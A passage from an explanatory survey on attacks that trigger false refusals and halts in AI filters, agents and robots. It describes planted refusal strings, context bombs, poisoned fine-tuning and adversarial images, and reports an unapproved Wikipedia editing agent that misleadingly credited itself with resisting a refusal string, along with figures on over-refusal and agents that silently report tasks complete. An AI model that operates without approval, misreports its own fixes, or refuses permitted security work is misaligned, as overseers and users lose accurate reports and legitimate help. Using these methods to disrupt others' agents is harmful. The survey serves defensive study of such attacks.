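Texts optimised on Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 66% of requests, Vicuna 55% and the first Llama Guard 28%, but GPT-4o mini only 0.7%. Adding an instruction to disregard everything before the attack text raised the GPT-4o mini figure to 44%, but this is closer to ordinary prompt injection, because a model that follows the instruction no longer has a harmless request to judge. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a text tuned on an open filter would work by itself against a company's private one.

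### What the defences cost

The researchers tested two kinds of defence designed against jailbreaks. One randomly changes the request before the filter judges it, in the hope that an optimised text stops working when a few characters change. Random insertions and replacements did little harm to the filter's normal performance, but the attack still succeeded at least about 60% of the time. Random patching, which overwrites part of the request, worked better against the attack but badly damaged the filter's normal performance.

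The other defence uses optimisation to find a protective text, then adds it to the end of each request. With either this defence or patching, the filter caught less than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones when nobody was attacking. Even in the best result, the attack still worked at least 40% of the time.

The researchers recommend the usual precautions against software flaws and phishing, and a manual check of the prompt template when many requests fail.

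### Training the error into the filter

An attacker can also corrupt the model on the server through fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. If the training data labels harmless requests "unsafe", the model learns to do the same. According to the study, the attacker could be an insider on the development team or an outside company that fine-tunes models for others.

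Far fewer people have this kind of access, but the attack is harder to undo. A user who suspects a template can delete it and see whether the service recovers. If the fault is in the model's parameters, there is nothing to fix on the user's machine, and the operator has to restore an earlier version of the model or retrain it on clean data.

### How realistic access to a template is

The study describes three ways to compromise a user's template. The attacker might exploit a flaw in the user's software, persuade the user to adopt a malicious template, or control a component that adds text to requests automatically.

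Its example of the first is AnythingLLM, a program for building applications on language models, which lets users edit templates on a settings page or in local files. The researchers counted 46 recorded vulnerabilities in it, most involving unauthorised access to files. This shows that such access can exist, but not that anyone has used it for this purpose. An attacker who can rewrite files on someone's computer could also do more harm than blocking their chatbot. The researchers respond that a few odd words in a template are less conspicuous than a program that has been shut down. That is a reason to edit the template if the aim is disruption, but an attacker who wanted data would probably copy the files instead.

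Malicious templates seem more plausible, since people copy prompts from articles and forums. The text has to look harmless for this to work, so the researchers worked hard to shorten it and remove toxic words. A meaningless phrase would still stand out in a two-sentence template, though perhaps not in a two-page one.

An attacker can use the third way without access to the template if an agent automatically adds a file's contents to its requests. The attacker then only has to control the file, as with context bombs, which are planted texts that make agents stop. But the attacker may not control where the text appears in the request. Against Llama Guard 3, placing the text at a random position reduced the success rate from 98% to 82% when toxic words were banned.

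### Altered images

Users can also introduce the attack themselves, for example by downloading an altered picture. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked four open filters that judge an image and a text prompt together. They made small changes to photographs of everyday scenes so that the filters rejected requests containing those photographs. Shi and colleagues call such false alarms unexplored, although the 2024 study had already produced them with text.

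The attacker publishes the images and can't predict what people will ask about them. The obvious method is to choose sample prompts and adjust the pixels until the filter classifies the image as unsafe with all of them. On one dataset, this made Llama Guard 3 Vision block 96.5% of requests with the sample prompts but only 69% with new ones, because the changes were tuned too closely to the samples. Shi and colleagues therefore added a second goal, which is to move the vector the filter computes for the altered image towards the vectors of a collection of truly unsafe images. The collection has to be varied, as the attack succeeded 38% of the time with a single unsafe image and 85% of the time with 100.

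Across the four filters and two sets of photographs, the attack blocked 76–86% of realistic requests that the search had not used. With the unaltered photographs, the same filters blocked at most 0.4%. The attacker could also choose which violation the filter reported. When the attacker aimed for violent crime, Llama Guard 3 Vision gave that label to about 80% of the altered images. This could matter to users of services that suspend accounts for violations.

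An image made for one filter worked on another less than 4% of the time, so the attacker needs the parameters of the exact filter in use. Shi and colleagues present this low transfer rate as an advantage for an attacker who wants to hurt a competitor without disrupting their own service, but it also protects any company that keeps its filter private. Their claim that the changes to the images are imperceptible is doubtful for the stronger version of the attack, whose images scored 0.31 on a standard measure of perceived difference, where 0 means no difference.

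Simple image processing gave partial protection, reducing the success rate of the weaker version from 78% to 71% with JPEG compression, 67% with blurring and 61% with smoothing. Shi and colleagues don't report how these steps affect a filter's ability to recognise unsafe images.

### How often filters reject harmless requests without an attack

Published false-alarm rates for recent filters range from a twentieth of one percent to more than a third:

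| Filter | Requests | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ | live traffic | 0.05% |
| Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers | live traffic | 0.38% |
| PGuard variants | real harmless queries | 3.7–5.1% |
| Guard model in a study of layered safeguards | harmless prompts matched to harmful ones | 26% |
| Granite-3.2-5B | harmless test prompts | 34% |

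Much of this spread comes from the choice of requests. The first two figures, from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), count every flagged exchange, but nearly all live traffic is harmless. The filters also look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. During development, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first set thresholds to fix the false-alarm rate at 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then paid people to look for jailbreaks that got through.

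The other filters cover broader categories of harm. The best variant of the filter introduced in *PGuard* (2026) blocked about 6% of queries in two collections of harmless prompts designed to look alarming. The 26% reported in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) includes refusals by the model behind the filter. That model refused 8% of the same prompts without the filter, so the filter accounts for about 18 percentage points. A prompt urging the model to be cautious brought the total to 39%.

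Whether a filter raises more false alarms or misses more harm can depend on the test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Llama Guard models raised almost no false alarms but missed 78–96% of harmful prompts. *TRACE* (2026), which also tests filters on the reasoning and final answers of reasoning models, found far more false alarms than missed harm for Llama Guard 2. A filter that rarely blocks ordinary requests can still be vulnerable to attack. Llama Guard 3 Vision, for example, blocked none of the unaltered photographs but more than 80% of the altered ones.

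Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is the clearest public example of a company choosing where to set its threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging work more often.

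At launch, Anthropic said that any safeguard triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, including correct blocks. This average can hide heavy losses in particular fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which the safeguards cut Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model blocked almost all biology queries at launch. In August, the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced the number of biology requests diverted from Fable 5 by about 85%. Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to the classifier distinguishing better between harmless and risky queries, which adjusting a threshold alone can't achieve.

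Most requests that these classifiers block go to a less capable Claude model, which can answer them. An attacker who deliberately triggered the classifiers would therefore often leave the user with a weaker answer rather than no answer.

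## Planted text that makes AI agents stop

An AI agent that works through web pages, files and logs reads a lot of text that strangers wrote, and a single line of it can stop the agent. In March 2026, a Wikipedia editor stopped an unapproved AI agent by posting a string of characters on its talk page that Anthropic had published for testing. In July, a security company hid text in fake credentials to make intruding agents refuse to continue. The company relied on subjects that AI developers make their systems refuse to deal with.

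### Two precursors in ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output and listed five other names with the same effect. The filter probably dates from 2023, when an Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery. The filter did not affect software that used OpenAI's models directly instead of through the ChatGPT website. OpenAI called the block on Mayer's name a mistake and lifted it.

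Outsiders could exploit the filter. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, wrote the name in faint lettering on a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could probably keep ChatGPT from processing a page by adding one of the filtered names to it.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted text can make ChatGPT keep refusing to answer across conversations. ChatGPT can save notes about a user and read them again in later chats. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* describes how text planted in a document or web page led ChatGPT to save a false note that the user liked to receive a maintenance notice in reply to every question. ChatGPT then gave that notice in every later chat until the user found and deleted the note. The only warning was a small "Memory updated" label.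 OpenAI had classed such tampering as a model safety issue, not a security issue. Rehberger disagreed, and an outsider's ability to shut down someone's account across every future chat is a good argument for his view.

### A test string for refusals

Anthropic streams Claude's replies to other companies' software a few tokens at a time while classifiers check the content. If a classifier detects a violation, the stream ends and a status field called the stop reason is set to "refusal". The user may already have seen part of a sentence. According to Anthropic's September 2025 documentation, the response included no message explaining the stop, so developers had to write their own. They also had to test that their software handled refusals, and the documentation gave them a fixed string that triggered one so that they didn't need to write a dangerous request.

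*The Refusal String Attack* compares the refusal string to the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus scanners flag by design so that people can check that the scanner is running. The AI agent that the Wikipedia editor stopped wrote the post under the name clawtom, and it also explained where the comparison fails. People run the EICAR file on their own machines, but anyone could leave the refusal string where somebody else's agent would read it. A scanner that finds the EICAR file can set it aside and carry on, whereas Claude stopped work on everything else in the conversation.

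The string worked wherever it appeared in the context. Frichette, in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists the main ways in:

- form fields whose contents the software copies into the model's instructions
- documents, support tickets and wiki pages in a RAG knowledge base
- tool results such as logs and error reports
- chats that several people share

People could also use the string to escape scrutiny. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik describes an automated assessment in which a model reads a submitted document and decides which checks to run. If the document's footer contains the string, the model stops before choosing any checks. Unless the surrounding software treats the stop as a fault, the record can look as if the assessment finished normally. In Frichette's similar example, a customer puts the string into their own sessions so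 that a compliance bot can't examine them.

The string is a borderline case of semantic denial of service. It reduced useful output to nothing while using almost no computation, which matches the two ratios in the working definition. But it had no meaning in any human language, and it worked only because Anthropic had assigned it one.

### Why one string caused repeated failures

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. To continue a conversation, the software stores the earlier turns and sends them all again with each new message. This is how a single string could cause a long outage:

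1. The agent opens a page that contains the string, and the software adds the page's text to the stored conversation.
2. The software sends the conversation to Claude and receives a refusal.
3. The software keeps the conversation, adds the next message or task, and sends everything again.
4. The string is still in the conversation, so Claude refuses again, even if the new message only asks for the time.

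Steps 3 and 4 repeat until someone removes the offending turn or clears the conversation. Anthropic told developers in its documentation to do this after every refusal and warned that refusals would otherwise continue. Software that only retried the request, which is sensible after a network fault, would have failed every time.

The damage therefore depended more on how long the software kept its history than on how often the attacker acted. One planted string disrupts a single conversation in a support tool that starts a new one for each customer, but it can disrupt weeks of work by an agent that keeps the same history for that long.

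A refusal can persist in three places, and each needs a separate fix. In the conversation history, it lasts until somebody resets the conversation. In saved memory, as in Rehberger's attack, it carries over into new conversations. If the string is still on the original web page, an agent that has recovered will fail again on its next visit.

### A blog and a Wikipedia talk page

The blogger Aphyr put the string on every page of a personal website, hoping to reduce spam written by language models. When a user asked Claude what was on one of these pages, Claude's chat service paused the conversation and reported that safety filters had flagged it. The string also affected ordinary readers who wanted a summary. Aphyr gives no figures on whether spam declined.

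Aphyr found two practical obstacles. Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the live version, so a change could take days to have an effect. Claude also ignored the string in ordinary paragraphs and reacted only where the page's markup marked it as code, possibly because the software that converts web pages to text for the model alters some punctuation outside code, so the string no longer matched.

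The Wikipedia case began in the first week of March 2026, when an account called TomWikiAssist started writing and editing articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers recognised the writing as machine-made and flagged it on 6 March. The agent behind the account then disclosed that it was an AI built on Claude. An editor posted the string on the account's talk page, where Wikipedia users leave each other messages, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

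The agent ran on a schedule, and each run that fetched the talk page ended immediately. According to Clawtom's post, finding the cause took twelve hours, mainly because the session stopped without an error message, as it would after a timeout or a bug. Anthropic's interface did return a refusal status, so the agent's software apparently did not report it. The first clue was a series of usage-policy violations in the logs. These suggested that the agent was doing something wrong, so its operator removed the Wikipedia task.

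Removing the task didn't help. The agent's stored context still held text from earlier visits, which would explain why it kept failing after it had stopped visiting Wikipedia. The operator eventually changed the code to replace the string before it reached the model, and also cleared the stored context.

About a week after the first attempt, an editor posted the string again, and this time the agent carried on. The Wikipedian explains that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts, which an editor discovered by searching the code's public record. In *The Interrogation* (clawtom, 2026), the agent writes that the string "doesn't affect my responses", which makes it sound as though the model had learned to resist. The Wikipedian's independent account matters because most of the technical detail comes from posts that a language model wrote about its own failure.

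The agent then posted a complaint that the editor's use of the string was harassment, and administrators responded by removing its access to the talk page. The editors were enforcing Wikipedia's rules, and to them the string was a defence against an unwanted agent. The operator, however, had experienced a denial of service that took a day to debug.

Clawtom also offered a filter to NanoClaw, the publicly available software the agent ran on. The filter was meant to delete the string from fetched web pages and search results. In the discussion of *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook* (clawtom, 2026), a reviewer found that the first version did nothing because it returned the cleaned text under the wrong field name. NanoClaw discarded that text and passed the original to the model. A test with the string itself would have exposed the fault. Clawtom had credited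 this filter with defeating the second attempt, but the operator's separate change seems a more likely cause.

The reviewer also objected that anyone could evade an exact match by adding a space or swapping in a similar-looking letter. This would be a serious weakness in a filter for ordinary attack text, but here it matters only if the altered string still triggers a refusal, and Aphyr's experience suggests that it might not.

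### What Anthropic changed

Frichette reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had patched the behaviour, so the string no longer caused a refusal. A mid-May version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation no longer includes the string.

Frichette had argued that the string was not a flaw in Claude, and that the risk came from developers who mixed untrusted text into their prompts without safeguards. This is partly right, since careful software would have filtered the string and reset the conversation. But agents and RAG systems are designed to take in outside text, and Anthropic could fix the problem for every customer at once. The documentation had told developers to send the string as the whole prompt, so a check that responded only in that case would still have worked for testing, and a string planted on a web page would not have triggered it.

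Although the string is gone, the current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* still warns that refusals will continue until the developer resets the conversation. Other text that triggers the classifiers can therefore cause the same repeated failure. The failure is now easier to diagnose because a refusal comes with a category, such as cybersecurity, and a short explanation. Anthropic also warns that a refused request in a batch job counts as "succeeded", and it recommends sending refused requests to a different Claude model.

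### Context bombs: decoys that make intruders refuse

Tracebit sells canaries, which are decoy resources such as fake passwords that alert a company when somebody reads them. In an earlier test, it let ten AI models attack a cloud account. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that the best model took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and that the canaries gave defenders only about an eight-minute head start. Tracebit therefore looked for a decoy that would stop the intruder as well as report it.

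Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes planting a short text in a decoy to trigger the safety guardrails of an agent that reads it. Malware authors have used similar text against AI tools that analyse their code.

The text has to be about a subject the agent will refuse. Tracebit mostly avoided hacking, because an agent that finds the decoy is already hacking. Text about sensitive biological topics stopped the leading Western models. Chinese-language text about topics that are politically sensitive in China stopped Chinese models running on Chinese providers' services. Adding common prompt-injection techniques, such as urgent warnings addressed to the agent, often strengthened the effect.

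Most texts that caused a refusal when presented alone failed to stop an agent in the middle of an attack. By then, the agent has usually read tens of thousands of tokens, and the planted text is a tiny part of its context. Tracebit first screened candidate texts in a small simulated account, where agents came across them during routine maintenance, and discarded most of the candidates.

The main test used a purpose-built account on Amazon Web Services (AWS), with about 300 resources and deliberate security mistakes that opened ten routes of attack. Each agent received login keys with few privileges and instructions to explore fully, avoid notice and do as much as possible without destroying anything. Some runs took place in a clean account. The others added one decoy credential containing a context bomb, and the agents knew nothing about it. Five models completed 152 runs in total across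 both conditions:

| Models | Outcome | Clean account | With context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five | Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| All five | At least one attack route completed | 91% | 15% |
| Opus 4.8 | Full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | At least one attack route completed | 90% | 0% |
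| DeepSeek 4 Pro | At least one attack route completed | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | At least one attack route completed | 80% | 22% |

The average number of routes completed per run fell from 1.53 to 0.16. If a completed route counts as the attacker's useful output, the ratio *u* is about 0.1.

The decoy disrupted the most serious attacks most because they require the most exploration. An agent can complete a minor step before it reads the decoy, but an agent seeking full control will usually search the stored credentials and find it. Refusals then tend to persist, as they did with Claude's test string. Tracebit's chief executive, Andy Smith, said agents keep refusing once the text is in their context, in remarks The Indian Express reprinted from Wired.

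### How far the results can be trusted

Tracebit sells the decoys it tested and now offers context bombs as an option in its product. It has published the texts, so others can repeat the tests, but these figures come from the company itself.

The fall is too large to be chance, but the figures for single models are less precise than they look. If the 152 runs were split evenly, each model would have about 15 in each condition. If Opus 4.8's true success rate against a context bomb were 18%, it would still fail all 15 runs in about one experiment in twenty.

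The test also can't fully separate the effect of the text from the effect of finding a decoy, because the clean account contained no decoys. A third set of runs, with a decoy that held an ordinary fake password, would have separated the two.

The choice of attacking models matters more. Tracebit did not test models with their guardrails removed, on which a context bomb seems least likely to work. It had not tested OpenAI's models either, and it could not test Claude Fable 5 because the model's guardrails prevented it. Opus 4.8 ran under an exception that Anthropic grants for security work, so an ordinary customer's agent might not match its 93%.

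Some of the stops may also depend on who runs the model. Tracebit's illustration of a halted DeepSeek run shows what looks like an error from the provider's content filter. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on their own hardware would avoid such a filter, but not any refusals trained into the model.

A context bomb can also stop the defender's own agents. Tracebit answers that a company can choose texts aimed at models it doesn't use, and that an agent fetching one particular password is unlikely to open a decoy. The second point is weaker for a security agent whose job is to search everything. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models already refused 43.8% of requests for help with securing systems and 34.3% of those for malware analysis. A person can reword a refused request. The paper predicts that an agent may instead fail silently and report the task complete, but it tested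 only people's requests.

According to the same study, context bombs are limited because attackers can choose a model without refusals or train the refusals away, while companies generally have to use models with safety training. If attackers do this, planted text that provokes refusals will mostly hurt defenders.

### A fixed string and a trained refusal

Anthropic could switch off its test string because no user's safety depended on it. It can't do the same with refusals about biological weapons, because the refusals that stop an intruder's agent also stop people who ask for help with such weapons. Xataka's *El 'prompt injection' ya tiene su propio contraataque* similarly describes political restrictions in Chinese models as a deliberate design decision, not a fault that a developer can simply repair.

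Text about a forbidden subject is also harder to filter than a known test string, because it can be worded in endless ways. In Tracebit's early tests, even text in a simple encoding that most people wouldn't read still worked about 90% of the time, because the models decoded it. But a sensitive subject is somewhat less reliable for the attacker than the test string, which worked on demand. The subject has to be one that the particular model refuses, and it has to trigger the refusal even in a long context.

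Developers can still make trained refusals harder to exploit by teaching a model to distinguish a request from a passage it reads. MutedRAG, which plants a dangerous request in a document, blocked only 6% of questions on GPT-5.2, but context bombs stopped Opus 4.8 in July 2026. The two tests used different models and tasks, so they don't show whether the difference comes from the training, the planted text or a separate classifier that reads the whole context.

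In October 2026, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* extended the term "context bomb" beyond refusals to nine kinds of deceptive trap. Tracebit tested the traps on seven models, this time against a baseline that already contained ordinary canaries. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that the traps cut attack success by up to 91% and made a successful attack up to 23 times as expensive.

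Several of these traps give the agent pointless work, such as cracking layers of encryption, which is closer to resource exhaustion. One trap, a fake security report that labels real targets as decoys, is plainly semantic. Some agents treated it as real and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited. Such a trap doesn't rely on the model's guardrails, so it might also work on a model that refuses nothing. But it doesn't work on every model. OpenAI's Astra reached its objectives sooner with the fake report than without it.

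## Spoken safety warnings that halt robots

Makers of household robots want them to halt when somebody shouts that a child is in the way, so a false safety warning can stop one. A context bomb, by contrast, has to raise a subject that developers trained the model to refuse. In April 2026, Steinberg and Gal exploited this by adding short false warnings to what a simulated home robot heard. The most effective version used three different warnings and made one model halt in 98.3% of trials.

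### From a sound in the room to an action

In the kind of robot they studied, a spoken warning passes through four steps:

1. A microphone picks up whatever sound reaches it, from a person, a television or a five-dollar loudspeaker.
2. A speech-to-text program turns the sound into words.
3. The robot's software puts the words into the model's context under an audio label, next to the operator's instructions and a picture from the camera.
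4. The model chooses an action, and the software carries it out.

Transcription discards most of what a person would use to judge a spoken warning. Someone in the room can hear roughly where a shout came from and whether it sounds frightened or recorded, but the transcript holds only the words. If a parent and a loudspeaker both say "stop", the model receives the same text, and only other context, such as the picture or a label naming the speaker, could distinguish them.

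Some newer systems skip the transcript and give the language model a representation of the sound itself. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) survey both designs in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* and point out that speech carries information about the speaker and the surroundings that a transcript loses. Even with that information, the robot has to work out who spoke, whether they were talking to it, and whether they are allowed to give it orders. A recording or a synthetic voice can also imitate an authorized speaker.

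### The simulated robot

Steinberg and Gal tested four vision-language models, which process images as well as text: Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, and two open models, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model played a home assistant about half a metre tall. It received an AI-generated picture of a kitchen, garage or other household scene and chose one of about 25 functions, such as picking up an object, cleaning a surface, alerting a person or stopping.

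The attack used 15 phrases of one to five tokens. Eight were commands to stop, three of them in Chinese, and seven were warnings of a hazard such as smoke, a spill or an overheating motor. The phrases appeared in the audio log, from either an unknown speaker or a "verified operator", or inside the operator's own text message. The tests used seven system prompts, one for a plain home assistant and six that added a defensive rule.

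The same words stopped the robot in 8.1–14.1% of trials when they came through the audio log, but in only 2.2–4.4% when they came in the operator's message, even though the robot is supposed to obey the operator. Steinberg and Gal think the audio label makes the words look like a sensor reading.

These tests involved no robot movement or audio. The phrases went into the log as text, so the experiment covers the last two of the four steps. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested more of the path on a simulated wheeled robot, passing synthetic speech through the transcription program Whisper to a language model that controlled the wheels. Dorzhiev was trying to send the robot to the wrong place rather than halt it. Whisper transcribed one command with a word error rate of 92%, and the robot still went the wrong way in 29 of 30 runs. Poor transcription is therefore not a reliable protection, although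 Whisper received clean audio files rather than sound from a loudspeaker across a noisy room.

### Which warnings worked

The attack success rate (ASR) in this study is the share of trials in which the robot stops completely. Without a warning, the robot stopped completely in under 0.5% of trials. With the plain prompt, the five strongest phrases stopped the robot in 45% of trials on InternVL, 70% on GPT-5 Nano, 71% on Gemini and 84% on Qwen.

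A robot can also lose time without stopping. Steinberg and Gal therefore add a disruption success rate (DSR):

DSR = (hard stops + false alerts to a person + bare acknowledgements) ÷ trials

A bare acknowledgement is a turn in which the robot notes that it heard the warning and does nothing else. The two measures rank the warnings differently. These averages cover all four models and all seven prompts, with no baseline subtracted:

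| Warning | Hard stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective command to stop | 44% | 59% |
| Least effective command to stop | 11% | 47% |
| Overheating motor | 16% | 52% |
| Smoke | 6% | 49% |
| Gas leak | 5% | 59% |
| Hand caught in a mechanism | 4% | 24% |
| Chemical spill | 3% | 24% |
| Child in danger | 3% | 28% |
| Structural crack | 2% | 39% |

Direct commands caused the most hard stops. Steinberg and Gal argue that, among warnings about hazards, the models resist those that a camera can check. For example, an image can show that the floor is dry when a warning reports a spill, but it can't show a motor's temperature.

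The hard stops alone give this explanation only modest support. A gas leak is as invisible as a hot motor, yet the gas leak warning seldom stopped the robot. Alerting somebody to a gas leak seems a better response than freezing on the spot, though, so the low rate of hard stops doesn't mean that the model treated the warning as false. The disruption figures fit the explanation better. The gas leak warning caused more disruption than any other phrase, mostly through alerts and acknowledgements, while the warnings about the caught hand, the spill and the child caused the least. Smoke is harder to explain, since a camera ought to see it.

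The language of the warning also affected how often it worked. A Chinese order to stop immediately halted Qwen in 69% of trials, compared with 39% for the English equivalent. On GPT-5 Nano, the English version worked more often, in 25% of trials compared with 14% for the Chinese.

### Different warnings against repeated ones

An attacker with a loudspeaker can play more than one warning. Steinberg and Gal compared repeating one phrase with combining different phrases, using the six most effective ones. The share of trials that ended in a hard stop was:

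| Model | One phrase | Same phrase twice | Two different | Same phrase three times | Three different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 75% | 78% | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 65% | 69% | 97% | 59% | 96% |
| InternVL3.5 | 38% | 36% | 66% | 29% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70% | 46% | 90% | 43% | 90% |

Variety beat repetition on every model. On Qwen and InternVL, saying the same thing again actually made the robot less likely to stop.

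The paper reports an advantage of "2–8×", but dividing the figures in this table gives 1.0–2.0 for two phrases and 1.2–2.7 for three. An eightfold advantage was impossible here because the lowest rate with repetition was 29% and no rate can exceed 100%. Larger multiples are possible with weaker phrases, such as hazard reports, which stopped the robot in only 2.8% of trials when repeated.

These ratios understate the effect when the success rate is already high. On Gemini, three different phrases multiplied the success rate by only 1.2, but the share of trials in which the robot kept working fell from 20% to under 2%.

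### Do the models treat two warnings as corroboration?

Steinberg and Gal suggest that a model takes two different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. This would be sound reasoning if the warnings really were independent. In terms of probability,

odds of an emergency after two warnings = odds before × L₁ × L₂

where each L says how many times likelier that warning is in an emergency than otherwise. Suppose the odds before are 1 to 100 and each L is 20. One warning raises the probability of an emergency to about 17%, and a second independent one raises it to 80%. If both come from the same loudspeaker, the second adds almost nothing. A transcript doesn't reveal that they share a source, so a model can make the right calculation on a false assumption.

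A simpler explanation is that a second phrase gives the model another chance to react. To test this, the researchers compared pairs of stop commands with pairs made up of a command and a hazard report. Alone, commands stopped the robot in 19.5% of trials and hazard reports in 5.2%. Two commands stopped it in 28.0%, and a command with a hazard report in 31.3%. Steinberg and Gal stress that pairing raised the rate three times as much for hazard reports as for commands. But the hazard reports were paired with commands, which would have raised the rate from 5.2% even if the model had judged each phrase separately.

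A better comparison asks what two separate chances would produce:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This comes to 24% for a command with a hazard and 35% for two commands. The mixed pair did better than that and the pair of commands did worse, as the corroboration hypothesis predicts. The check is rough because the averages combine models and phrases that behave very differently, but it supports the hypothesis more directly than the threefold gain does.

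The models' explanations are weaker evidence than they seem. When the robot stopped after two different warnings, 63% of its explanations cited at least two kinds of signal, compared with 46% after a repeated warning. But the required reply format puts the action before the explanation, and a language model writes in order, so the written explanation can't have influenced the choice. Steinberg and Gal call corroboration a hypothesis and leave the mechanism to future work.

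### Defences that turn a stop into a stall

The six defensive prompts all reduced hard stops on average, and by a lot in most cases. Disruption fell much less. The table gives results for the five most effective phrases, again without subtracting a baseline:

| Rule in the prompt | Hard stops, average | DSR, Gemini | DSR, GPT-5 Nano | DSR, InternVL | DSR, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 77% | 70% | 45% | 96% |
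| Obey only the operator's registered voice | 58% | 44% | 75% | 59% | 100% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 31% | 31% | 11% | 71% | 86% |
| Slow down and alert the operator | 24% | 53% | 25% | 34% | 100% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22% | 21% | 14% | 34% | 100% |
| Distrust all audio | 12% | 5% | 27% | 34% | 98% |
| Wait for three warnings in five seconds | 9% | 39% | 5% | 32% | 87% |

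Several of the rules require something the model can't do or are easy for an attacker to get around. The model can't check a voice against a register from a transcript, so voice checks have to happen before transcription. Qwen's hard stops rose from 84% to 94% with that rule. A camera can't refute a command to stop, because the command makes no factual claim. The rule about three warnings gives the lowest rate against a single phrase, but an attacker can easily play three warnings. The rule about reasoning first conflicts with a reply format that puts the action first, which may be one reason it didn't do better.

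Qwen's results under the instruction to distrust all audio show why DSR is useful. Its hard stops fell from 84% to 10%, but in another 88% of trials it chose the acknowledge function and did nothing else on that turn. Its messages typically stated that it had heard the alert, would not act on audio and would continue with its instructions. Hard stops and acknowledgements together give a DSR of 98%.

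The paper's figures for Qwen's baseline disagree, so it is unclear how much of this the attack caused. The paper reports a net effect of 31.5 percentage points above the control, which implies that the robot stalled in 66.5% of trials with no warning. But it also reports that Qwen acknowledged something in only 5–25% of control trials, depending on the prompt. With a baseline of 25%, the net effect would be 73 points. Alerts could account for some of the gap, but the paper doesn't reconcile the figures.

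The attack severely reduces useful output on either baseline figure. If the robot did something useful in 33.5% of turns without the attack and 2% with it, the ratio *u* from the working definition is 0.06. If it started from 75%, *u* is about 0.03. The baseline also affects how much of the waste is due to the attack, since a robot that starts from 33.5% already wastes about two turns in three.

DSR also counts a wasted turn as heavily as a frozen robot, though their practical effects can differ greatly. Each acknowledgement replaces one useful action, so the damage depends on how often warnings arrive. A warning on every tenth turn would slow the robot by about a tenth. Part of the problem comes from the test software, which allowed only one action per turn. A robot that could acknowledge the warning while it kept wiping the table would lose very little.

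False alerts are harder to dismiss. The rule to alert the operator produces them by design. Steinberg and Gal count them as disruption because people who receive too many stop paying attention.

### Longer conversations

The researchers also ran four-turn conversations in which the model could see its own earlier replies. With the plain prompt, turns containing a warning ended in a hard stop 87% of the time on Qwen, 78% on InternVL, 63% on Gemini and 24% on GPT-5 Nano.

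Steinberg and Gal describe this as a three- to fourfold increase for Qwen and InternVL, from 28% and 18% in single turns. Those lower rates seem to be averages that include many weak phrases. With the five strongest phrases, the single-turn rates were already 84% for Qwen and 45% for InternVL. Compared with single turns using those phrases, the longer conversation made little difference to Qwen and made GPT-5 Nano much less likely to stop. A robot that has just described a room as dangerous may plausibly go on treating it that way, much as a refusal can persist in a chat history, but the size of the effect depends on which comparison is fair.

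In longer conversations, the instruction to distrust audio kept hard stops below 2% on three of the models and at 17% on InternVL, but disruption ranged from 31% to 79%. On Gemini, where the instruction had worked best, disruption rose from 5% in single turns to 31%.

### What it costs to ignore false alarms

Instructing models to distrust all audio also makes them ignore most genuine spoken warnings. Under that instruction, every model responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5 Nano responded to 0.6%.

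A little decision theory shows why this is so hard to avoid. Let *q* be the share of warnings that are genuine, *H* the harm from ignoring a genuine one, and *S* the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile when

*q* > *S* / (*S* + *H*)

If ignoring a real warning is 999 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the robot should stop whenever more than one warning in a thousand is real. A sensibly cautious robot is therefore easy to halt with false alarms. An attacker who plays enough of them can also push the share of warnings that are real below that threshold. Ignoring warnings then becomes the better policy, even though a real one might still come.

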